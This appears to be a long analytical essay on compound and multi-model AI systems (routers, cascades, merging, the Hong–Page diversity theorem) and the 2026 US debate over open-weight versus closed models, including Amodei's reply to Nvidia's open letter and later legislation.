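A system with several components can also use information that the model never learned. For example, a search tool can fetch this morning's prices, which are too recent to be in the training data. A company may also want an assistant that answers each employee only from the files that employee is allowed to read. Training the model on all the files would put everything into one set of weights, so the developer needs a separate component that checks permissions before passing any files to the model.

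Separate components also make a system easier to control and trust. Training influences a model's behaviour but can almost never guarantee that the model will avoid a particular output. A filter can block that output after the model produces it, and a retrieval tool can supply sources that let users check a claim.

Finally, budgets differ between applications. A tool that suggests code as a programmer types needs a cheap, fast model. Someone who wants a correct legal opinion might pay a few dollars, but a single call to GPT-4 cost only a few cents, so a developer needs a way to spend the rest on improving the answer.

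Reasoning models have since weakened part of this case, because they provide some of the benefit developers got from calling a model repeatedly, and some of what the user with the legal question was willing to pay for. The argument about permissions is much less affected, because a model's owner still has to decide which files it may open for whom, however capable the model becomes.

Zaharia and colleagues admit that combined systems are harder to tune, because a search engine or a program that runs code has no weights for joint training to adjust. They offer DSPy, a framework developed in academia, as a partial answer. A programmer describes each step and chooses a measure of success for the whole system, and DSPy tries different instructions and examples for each step and keeps those that raise the final score. Some of the group work at Databricks, which sells software for choosing among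 models, but the argument about permissions does not depend on whose software a company buys.

### Many specialists behind one interface

Zaharia and colleagues can make their case with one model and a few tools, whereas *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) calls for thousands of models. It argues that no single model can be the best at every task, and that fixing one problem in a model often causes others. Because all of a model's abilities share the same weights, further training in medicine can make it worse at law. The undivided design in Baldwin and Clark's model has the same problem, since its developer must accept the good and bad changes together. Developers of a specialised model can improve it without affecting anyone else's, and they have fewer kinds of request to test.

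Thousands of specialised models already exist on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Quirke and colleagues argue that these models are little used because using the best one for each job means learning several interfaces, paying for several subscriptions and remembering which model is good at what. Their proposal, "expert orchestration", puts all the models behind one interface. "Judges" score the models' answers for qualities such as accuracy, legality or lack of bias, and routers use those scores to choose a model for each request. A small firm could then win customers by being the best in one field, without building a general assistant.

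Supporters of specialised components cite theories about the division of labour, including David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed that even a country that is better at producing everything gains by concentrating on what it does best and trading for the rest. His argument works because the country's workers have limited time. For AI, the limit is computing power, because a company can run as many copies of its best model as its computers allow. If the large model needs ten times as much computing power as a specialist, there is a good reason to use the specialist for work it can do, but if they need the same amount, the theory gives no reason to use the weaker one.

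Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialists will be adaptations of foundation models, at least for now, and argue that orchestration gets more value out of those models. That argument is fair, but the specialists would still depend on whoever trains the next foundation model. They also say that a few companies could come to dominate the routing itself. Six of the ten people behind the proposal work at Martian, which makes a router.

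### Why different models might find more

Singer and Garzino Demo want many models for another reason. They expect groups of AI agents that think differently to make discoveries that one agent would miss, as communities of scientists do.

A varied group explores more approaches to a problem. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, working with different tools, used those constraints to work out the double helix. Varied groups are also slower to abandon an idea. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, partly because an influential study from the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept studying bacteria, and by 1984 they had strong evidence that bacteria were the cause. A group can also have some members pursue unlikely ideas while others check results, and one researcher would find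 it hard to do both at once.

Variety in human groups leads to meetings and quarrels. Singer and Garzino Demo think AI agents would avoid most of this and that their computing costs would often be negligible. That seems too optimistic, because if five agents each read the other four's drafts before revising their own, the group processes twenty drafts in every round.

A developer can make agents differ by running one model with more randomness in its choice of words, or by prompting copies of it to reason as an economist and as a political theorist. The deepest differences come from training models on different data or using different architectures, because such models are less likely to make the same mistakes. The agents can then work as a small team of equals, as a laboratory in which one agent assigns tasks to the rest, or as separate groups that see one another's work only when it is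 finished. Separate groups protect unusual ideas because a cautious manager cannot stop them early.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also think that intelligence grows through social organisation. They argue that earlier leaps, such as language and writing, let larger groups think together without improving any individual brain. A Sumerian scribe, for example, did not need to understand the economy that his grain accounts helped to run.

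Their most striking evidence, however, comes from inside single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a conversation, in which different points of view question and correct one another. Nobody trained the models to do this, and it increased when developers rewarded base models only for accurate reasoning. They say that encouraging such conversation showed it to be one cause of the models' better results on hard problems.

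Supporters of a single large model could use the same finding to argue that if one model can usefully debate with itself, a developer may not need several. Singer and Garzino Demo disagree, because all of a model's internal critics share the gaps in its training data. If the model never learned about some chemical reaction, a second critic drawn from the same model probably can't supply the missing information. But they also claim that differently prompted copies of one model can deliver the benefits of diversity, which seems to conflict with this objection. The two claims are consistent only if prompts help a model use what it has already learned and different training supplies what it lacks. In that case, a company could get part of the benefit from its own model but would need other models for the rest.

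### The Hong–Page theorem

Singer and Garzino Demo, like Quirke and colleagues, rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability", but its conditions are narrow:

- There is a limited set of possible solutions, everyone agrees on the value of each, and one is the best.
- Each problem solver starts from some solution, moves to one at least as good, and stops there.
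- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search stands short of the best solution, at least one type of solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score, with no ties.
- The members of a group take turns, each starting from where another stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

Under these conditions, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a group picked at random from the pool will do better than a group of the same size made up of the best individual solvers.

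Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the search is equally likely to start at any of them. Solver P moves from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, but gets stuck at 3. Solver Q can move from 3 to 4, but gets stuck at 1 and 2. P scores 3.5 on average and Q scores 2.75. Two copies of P still score 3.5, because both get stuck at 3. P and Q together always reach 4, because Q can continue from 3 when P gets stuck there.

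In outline, the proof is that the best solvers in a very large pool are all copies of the same solver, while a large random group almost certainly contains at least one solver of every type, so someone in it can always take the next step. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial, since it compares copies of one solver with a group that, by assumption, can always make progress. The random group also includes the best solver. The theorem does not show that a varied group of weak solvers beats a varied group of strong ones.

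Thompson also criticised the computer simulations that Hong and Page ran alongside the proof, in which agents searched for high values around a circle of randomly chosen numbers. She attributed the mixed groups' success to randomness instead of diversity. Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation results. In the same year, however, he and a group led by Patrick Grim found that the result depended on how random the landscape of solutions was, and that groups of the best agents could win on smoother landscapes. They advised caution in drawing broad conclusions from such models.

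The theorem's use of identical copies looks like its most artificial part when applied to people, since no employer can hire twenty copies of its best engineer. It is realistic for AI, because any developer can run twenty copies of its best model. Hong and Page's reasoning is a good warning that those copies may all get stuck in the same place. However, copies of a language model vary more than copies of P, because the model generates its words partly at random and may try a different approach on a second attempt.

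The other conditions are harder to meet. Every member of the group must be able to tell which of two solutions is better, which is easy for programs that can be tested but difficult for business plans. For any imperfect solution, at least one member must also be able to improve it, and adding models does not guarantee that. So the theorem makes it plausible that a mixed group can beat copies of its best member, but developers can find out whether it does only by testing real models.

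### Routing and cascades

A developer who wants the benefits of several models has to decide when to use each one. A router decides before any model has answered. A trained router, like the one Feng and colleagues used, predicts the best model from the request alone. Quirke and colleagues describe a version called CARROT that predicts both the quality and the cost of each model's answer. Such a router can pick the model with the highest value of:

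predicted quality − λ × cost

Here λ is the amount of quality the user will give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose the router predicts a quality of 0.92 from a small model that costs 1 and 0.96 from a large one that costs 10. With λ at 0.01, the small model scores higher, at 0.91 against 0.86. For a medical question the user might set λ at 0.001, and the large model would then score higher, at 0.95 against about 0.92.

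A cascade waits to see an answer before deciding. The cheap model always goes first, a judge scores its answer, and the system calls the expensive model only if the score is too low. If the cheap model costs 1, the expensive one costs 10, and 20% of requests go on to the second stage, the average cost is:

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per request and an expensive one costs 10. A cascade tries the cheap model first and passes a request on if a judge rejects the answer. If it passes on 20% of requests, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units, before counting the judge, which is 70% less than sending everything to the expensive model. A router that sent the same 20% straight to the expensive model would cost slightly less, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units, because only one model would answer each request. But it would have to identify the hard requests without the cheap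 model's answers as evidence. The cascade saves money as long as it passes on fewer than 90% of requests, again before counting the judge. Users with hard requests also have to wait for both models.

The quality of the answers depends heavily on the judge. Suppose the cheap model answers 85 of 100 requests correctly and the expensive one 95. A good judge sends 20 requests to the expensive model, including 12 of the 15 that the cheap model got wrong. If the expensive model gets 16 of those 20 right, the cascade answers 93 correctly, almost as many as the expensive model alone. A judge that picks 20 at random catches only about three of the mistakes, and the cascade answers about 87 correctly. The cost is 3 either way, so a company that tracks only its spending would not notice the difference.

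### Exchanging drafts and merging weights

Routers and simple cascades give the user one model's answer, while other methods use several models on the same request. In the simplest of these, each model answers separately and the system takes a majority vote. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

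Models can also exchange drafts. Each writes an answer, reads the others' answers, and revises its own or points out errors in theirs. After one or more rounds, the system takes a vote, has a judge choose, or has another model combine the drafts. Combining can keep the correct parts of each answer, which a vote cannot do. Exchanging drafts takes more computation and time. Three models that write one draft each and revise it once make six calls, and using a final model to combine the results adds a seventh. A model can also give up a correct answer after reading a confident wrong one, so more discussion does not always help.

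Merging combines the models before anyone asks a question. It works best on models with a common ancestor, such as two copies of one base model that different groups have fine-tuned. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the copy tuned for law and 0.47 in the copy tuned for medicine. Averaging the two copies gives 0.515. Another method adds both changes to the base, 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03, and gives 0.53. The developer repeats this for every weight. When one change is an increase and the other a decrease, as in this example, they partly cancel, so the merged model may lose some of what each group taught it.

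Models trained separately from the start are much harder to merge, even when they share an architecture. They may store similar abilities in different places, so averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated abilities. When averaging works, the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. But it is a single model, so nobody can replace the medical part without redoing the merge.

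## Open weights for everyone or control by a few developers

A system built from many parts can still belong to one company, so the arguments for specialised components do not settle who should hold the weights. In July 2026, Kimi K3 set off a public dispute over that question in Washington. The Chinese model, whose weights Moonshot AI had promised to publish, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

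Axios reported on July 20 that US officials had been looking for ways to limit Chinese models since 2025. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* describes the options. The Commerce Department discussed adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would probably have forced American companies to get a licence before using the laboratories' technology. The National Security Agency discussed a public warning about security risks. The White House discussed an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures. Commerce also circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, but officials who wanted lighter regulation stopped them.

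The government could also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described how in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." A bank, for example, might avoid a Chinese model because it fears what its regulator will say next year. Ball thought the government should not also frighten the largest cloud companies, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". The Decoder calls the post a prediction, but his remark that there is "a happy middle ground here" reads more like advice.

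Opponents of such restrictions had two main objections. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the biggest closed-model companies already took most of the revenue and now wanted the government to remove their competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research, because researchers can study and modify open weights more freely than closed models. Ball's approach partly avoids the second objection, since researchers could still use the models hosted by cloud companies. It does not address the first, and it does nothing about criminals, since they are not regulated enterprises.

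### The letter and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The New York Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two companies would win over the White House and lock in their market position, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The executives prepared a counter-argument through private messages and calls.

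Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

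OpenAI's signature seems consistent with its earlier statements, although it looks like a reversal. The company had already told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". It wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, which the letter does not rule out.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on July 27, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims about safety. The next day he joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

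### The arguments for open weights

The letter's signatories expect open weights to increase competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers as well as model developers. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, explains the effect on prices. Any company with servers can host a published model, so hosts undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of computing. Suppose it costs $1 to process a million tokens. A sole supplier might charge $5, but if ten companies host the same model, any that charges $5 will lose customers to the others.

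Open weights also protect customers from being tied to one supplier, because customers can adapt the model themselves and move it to another host. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), supports the letter but thinks that open weights are no longer enough. From the same model, one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line. They differ in the harness, the software around the model. Krikorian says the big labs are quietly locking up this layer, and he compares their customers to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software.

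He advises developers to use open harnesses, store their application's memory in a portable format, and keep a second model ready. If he is right, a company could download a model and still be unable to leave its supplier, because years of records and settings would be stuck in a closed harness. The control promised in the letter would then cover only the model layer of the stack.

The signatories also argue that a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They compare this with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

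The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and most developers withhold the training data. Outsiders can still run experiments on an open model that they could not run on a closed one, such as retraining the model to see whether its safeguards survive. But fixes spread less reliably than they do in open-source software. Most software users want the repaired version, whereas someone using a model to write malicious code has good reason to keep the old one.

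The signatories also say that open weights let organisations control their own data and technology, which they connect with American "sovereignty". The same reasoning applies to other countries. A foreign government can cut off access to an online service, but it cannot easily stop a model already running on someone else's computers. US export controls had recently taken Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

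Downloading a model makes a company independent of the developer only for that version. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor can keep using K2.5, but if it wants a better base model it must wait for Moonshot to release one, find another supplier or train its own. People who care about national independence can therefore favor Chinese open weights because Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded model, or oppose them because American companies rely on Beijing for the next one.

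The letter's broadest argument is that America's lead in AI will depend less on having the best single model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Its signatories want organisations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and use "efficient, specialized models everywhere else", which is how a router divides work. Krikorian sees a contest between two national strategies, with the United States betting on control and China on adoption.

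Adrian Cox, a Deutsche Bank analyst quoted in *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026), recalls that VHS video recorders beat Betamax, which people considered technically superior, because JVC licensed VHS widely. An open model might similarly beat a more capable closed one by being cheap, good enough and available everywhere. But Cox expects open and closed models to coexist, as Android phones and iPhones do.

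### The pluralist objection to the goal itself

The companies behind the letter want more people to have advanced AI, whereas an older group of critics objects to the kind of AI that companies are trying to build. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues criticise the pursuit of large autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. They argue that this approach treats intelligence as something a machine has on its own, when intelligence is social and depends on relationships. They say it also leads developers to judge machines by how well they imitate people instead of how much they help them, and concentrates money and decisions in a small engineering elite.

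"How AI Fails Us" calls for funders to support many approaches that help people work together. Its examples include the personal computer, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. In one of these experiments, people write short statements about a proposed policy and vote on one another's. Software then groups people by how they voted and picks out the statements that opposing groups both support. The software does not decide the policy, but it helps thousands of people find out where they agree. James Evans, who co-wrote the paper, later joined Bratton and Agüera y Arcas in making a similar argument about AI agents.

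Open weights would answer only part of this objection. If a company publishes a model designed to replace nurses, every hospital can own a copy, but the model's purpose stays the same. A closed product that helps nurses share what they know might be closer to what Siddarth and her colleagues want, though they would presumably still object to one company controlling it.

In 2021, Siddarth and her colleagues called the pursuit of autonomous general systems unproductive as well as dangerous. The claim that it is unproductive has held up poorly, since Anthropic now produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, according to Willison. But their warning about concentrated power does not depend on the technology failing, and if anything it matters more when the technology works.

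### Why Amodei worries about published weights

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its models' weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army and police.

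Amodei's second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (they may pursue aims their developers did not intend). A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and close the customer's account. Once a model's weights are published, it is very difficult to apply safeguards or monitor use, and nobody can recall the copies. He adds that it does not matter whether the model comes from China.

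He also doubts that giving everyone the same abilities would help defenders as much as attackers. His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but developing, producing and distributing a defence would take years even at best. The letter's signatories, who have cybersecurity in mind, argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect and respond to attacks.

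Krikorian's best objection is that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, not from the model, so it affects only customers. He says the people Amodei fears were never customers. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and several of the strongest come from companies over which the US government has little power.

This objection is strong if an open model can already do what the attacker wants. It is weaker if only a closed model can, because the attacker then has to become a customer or steal the model. Keeping a model closed therefore gives defenders time until an open model catches up, and the value of that time depends on the threat. If an open model follows four months after a closed one, roughly the gap that AI Central reported, a software company that needs six weeks to repair the flaws found by the closed model will finish well before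 attackers can download a similar model, but a vaccine that takes two years will arrive twenty months after they can.

Amodei and the signatories can therefore both be right, for different threats. Four months may make a real difference in cybersecurity, but closed weights do little against a biological threat if open models catch up soon afterwards. To keep a dangerous ability from attackers for longer, governments would have to stop every developer, including those in China, from publishing models that have it. Amodei accepts this, saying that testing must be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them.

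### Fewer developers and an agreement to slow down

Control by a few developers might also make it easier to slow AI development if it became too dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that competition could push companies to automate AI research faster than anyone can manage safely. It does not call for fewer developers, but an agreement to slow down would be easier to negotiate and verify among a few companies than among many.

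For example, suppose each company has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three companies (0.9^3) and 12% with twenty (0.9^20). In practice the decisions are not independent, since one company that cheats gives the others a reason to cheat too.

Published weights could make the leading companies less willing to pause AI development, because they give newcomers a better starting point. Cursor, for example, did not have to train a model from scratch to make Composer 2. If the leaders stopped for a year, others could keep improving the best published model and close the gap.

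However, the argument applies more to computing power than to weights. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that would still be true if they all published their weights. A company can also publish its current model and still agree not to train a larger one. This is why Amodei's main proposal is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. He argues from the scaling laws that Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips.

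A small group of companies that agrees to slow down also looks like a cartel. Each company might make more money if none had to spend as much on the next model, and competition law exists partly to prevent such arrangements. According to the Manhattan Institute, the labs have asked Congress for legal protection so they can cooperate on security threats. The government would have to judge whether an agreement protects the public or the companies' profits.

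### The debate over a single national project

Some people would go further and combine the leading companies' work in one national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A single project would end the race among American companies. The government could protect one set of weights the way it protects military secrets, and could negotiate a slowdown with China without first getting rival companies to agree.

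Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea of merging Western AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research group Forethought. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether a merger would slow the race. It would remove competition between Western companies, but China might respond to an official American project by speeding up its own.

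They were also unsure about security. One project could have better protection, but it would be a more attractive target for spies, and a single theft could give away everything.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that combining AI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because they worried about concentrated power. When several companies develop AI, each one limits what the others can do, and the government can compare their claims and buy from more than one. A single project would remove those checks, and whoever controlled it might gain abilities that nobody else could match.

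MacAskill and Hadshar considered a less extreme arrangement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States led it and at first held most of the votes, but other countries invested in it and received votes in return. A similar AI project would give more countries a say, although it would still put much power in one organisation.

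The argument about power also applies, with less force, to the present arrangement of three companies, which check one another better than a single company could check itself. Publishing the weights would let many more people examine what the companies had built, but it would also give the models' abilities to people whom nobody checks. The choice between open weights and control by a few developers depends on whether one powerful organisation or many dangerous individuals are more to be feared, and the answer may differ for a model that writes reports and one that can design viruses.

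### Where the two sides agree

Amodei's reply accepts several of the letter's points, although some accounts present the dispute as one between supporters and opponents of open models.

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights as a category? | No | No |
| Do open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control? | Yes | Yes, though he says competition increases "at least for some use cases" |
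| Can a developer control weights after publishing them? | No | No |
| How should governments deal with unlawful distillation? | With targeted legal and commercial rules | With targeted rules, including action against large-scale operations |
| Do open weights make AI safer? | They may be one of the most important paths to safety | At least as likely to do the opposite |
| Should the government require safety tests before release? | The letter does not ask for this | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |

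Amodei slightly overstates one disagreement with the letter. He rejects the claim that open-weight models "necessarily" make it easier to develop safeguards, but the letter says only that openness "may" be an important path to safety. Its claims about cyber defence are less cautious.

Testing is the most important difference. Amodei's rule formally treats open and closed models equally, but it could be harder for open models to pass. If a closed model fails because it helps people make malware, its developer can add a filter, restrict access to approved customers and resubmit it. Anyone who had downloaded an open model's weights could bypass these measures, so its developer would have to remove the ability from the model itself. Amodei mentions recent research on modular training that may help developers do this. Unless such methods work, mandatory testing might prevent developers from releasing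 the most capable open models, even without a ban on open weights.

The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". If they would accept a test result as demonstrating a harm, they and Amodei nearly agree. If they mean harm that has already happened to someone, they disagree seriously, because by then nobody can withdraw the weights. The signatories could reasonably reply that officials can imagine a danger in almost any technology. Requiring tests for specific abilities, with published limits, would answer much of that concern.

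### Who stands to gain

Both sides stand to make money from the policies they support. Nvidia sells chips, and HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* explains that open-weight models spread demand for them beyond a handful of leading AI developers. Ma notes that cheaper open models could instead reduce demand for chips. Huang evidently expects the larger number of buyers to matter more. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed, can sell computing power to customers who run open models. DoorDash, which also signed, uses Kimi for some internal tasks.

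Restrictions on cheap Chinese alternatives would help OpenAI and Anthropic, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public in July. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and said it was mostly about money and market power.

Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies, but says that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban is some evidence for that, because Anthropic would profit from one. But the policies he does propose would also help the company. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Large companies can also afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones, although he would exempt less capable models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics call distillation a standard part of AI development,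 and say Anthropic is badly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

These interests are a good reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not show which claims are false. A warning about a dangerous virus can be true even if the person giving it owns shares in a closed-model company.

In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott (2026) thinks the public should reject the choice between the two sides. He compares the open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier* and argues that together they lead to a two-tier industry. Customisable models would spread through the economy and public life, while the few companies that build frontier models would become indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules.

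The letter supports Scott's point. Its signatories ask the government for computing power, shared datasets and fewer restrictions, but the letter does not commit any of them to publishing a model. OpenAI and Google could sign it without changing how they sell their best models. Scott is less convincing if he means that open weights change nothing, because a hospital that can run and alter its own model has more control than one that can only rent access.

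### American policy since July

After the protests from Silicon Valley, the White House backed away from restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive. On August 4 officials presented AI companies with a framework for testing powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Submission is voluntary, though executives said skipping it would be risky. American open-weight models are exempt, but Xinhua reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might review them later if their abilities advance sharply.

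This is almost the reverse of what Amodei had asked for. The government checks the models that a company can still restrict after release and exempts the ones that nobody can recall. The exemption is easier to defend while American open models are well behind the frontier, because they are less likely to give attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere. If one of these models caught up and was released before the government changed the rule, the exemption would be a serious gap.

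The administration's support for open models has been uneven. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that in August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies for national security. Meanwhile, a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

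U.S. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on August 27, and a House subcommittee approved it on September 1, sending it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) describes its main provisions, none of which bans a model. The Commerce Department would have to find out what prevents people from adopting American open models and develop policies to help them do so. It would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with chemical or biological weapons, and publish comparisons with American models.

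Under the bill, an open model is "qualified" only if it is open enough and comes from an American developer. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese models, but the bill does treat openness more as a national advantage than as a principle.

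Senators have considered a broader law that could affect both kinds of model. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The power to block releases would matter most for open weights, because the government could not recall them once they were released.

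Pressure for restrictions on Chinese models returned in the autumn. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek's models from federal civilian agencies. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule, similar to one of Amodei's proposals, to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

On November 20 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. In their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, they conclude that American companies choose Chinese open models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and that no American open model competes with them on price and performance. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American telephone carriers bought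 because it was affordable and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which weakens the argument that many people inspecting an open model will find whatever is wrong with it.

The comparison with Huawei is useful but incomplete. A telephone company has to replace physical equipment, while a software company can often switch models much more cheaply, especially if it has followed Krikorian's advice and kept a second one ready. Switching costs more when a company has trained its own product on top of the Chinese model, as Cursor did.

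Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises 12 recommendations from a report by Garbarino and Moolenaar. They want the government to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. They therefore support both open weights and restrictions, depending on who publishes the model.

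The Manhattan Institute suggests another way to produce American alternatives. Labs that want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. This would give Amodei his tests and the letter's signatories a steady supply of models. The Institute acknowledges that this would be difficult, because the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the labs' most valuable technology.

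On November 24 the White House said its policy had always been "strong support" for open-weight models, but it was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a way to discourage companies from using Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. The plan is close to the approach Ball described in July.

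Some companies may stop using Chinese open-weight models before any rule requires it. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", although no American law prevents it from using them. It may also have a commercial reason, since its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models.

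## Whether combined systems outperform the best single model

A company such as Cursor can build its product on one model or combine several, so it needs to know which gives better results. A fair test would compare the combined system with the best single model available at the time and give both the same computing budget, since combined systems usually call their models many times for each question. Few published comparisons meet both conditions.

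### Thirty-two small models against Llama

Feng and colleagues tested combinations of up to 32 academic models on 15 tasks covering general questions, reasoning, knowledge, safety and instruction following. They compared the combinations with the contributed model that did best alone on each task, and with open models from around 2024, when the typical contributed model was trained. The largest of these open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 academic models put together.

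The best combined systems beat the strongest rival by an average of 15.42%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.09% to 21.13%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 55 counts as 10%. Results also improved by an average of 28.78% as the pool grew from two models to 32. The gains differ greatly between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Best combined system | Strongest rival | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
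| General questions | 81.3% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 79.7% | 75.7% | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 37.0% | 34.8% | 6.3% |
| Safety | 69.0% | 56.6% | 21.9% |
| Instruction following | 12.2 points | 8.4 points | 46.2% |

The five gains in the table average 16.6%, slightly more than the published figure, and the last two rows account for most of that average. The points in the last row come from a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Its scale has no natural zero, so a percentage gain on it means little. Adding 10 points to every score would leave the answers unchanged but shrink the 46% gain to 21%. Without the last row, the average gain is 9.2%.

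The improvement in instruction following is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Feng and colleagues had four other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compare one of the best combined systems with Llama, and the combined system won or tied in nearly every case. It also beat Llama on a test that uses a program to check whether answers follow the instructions.

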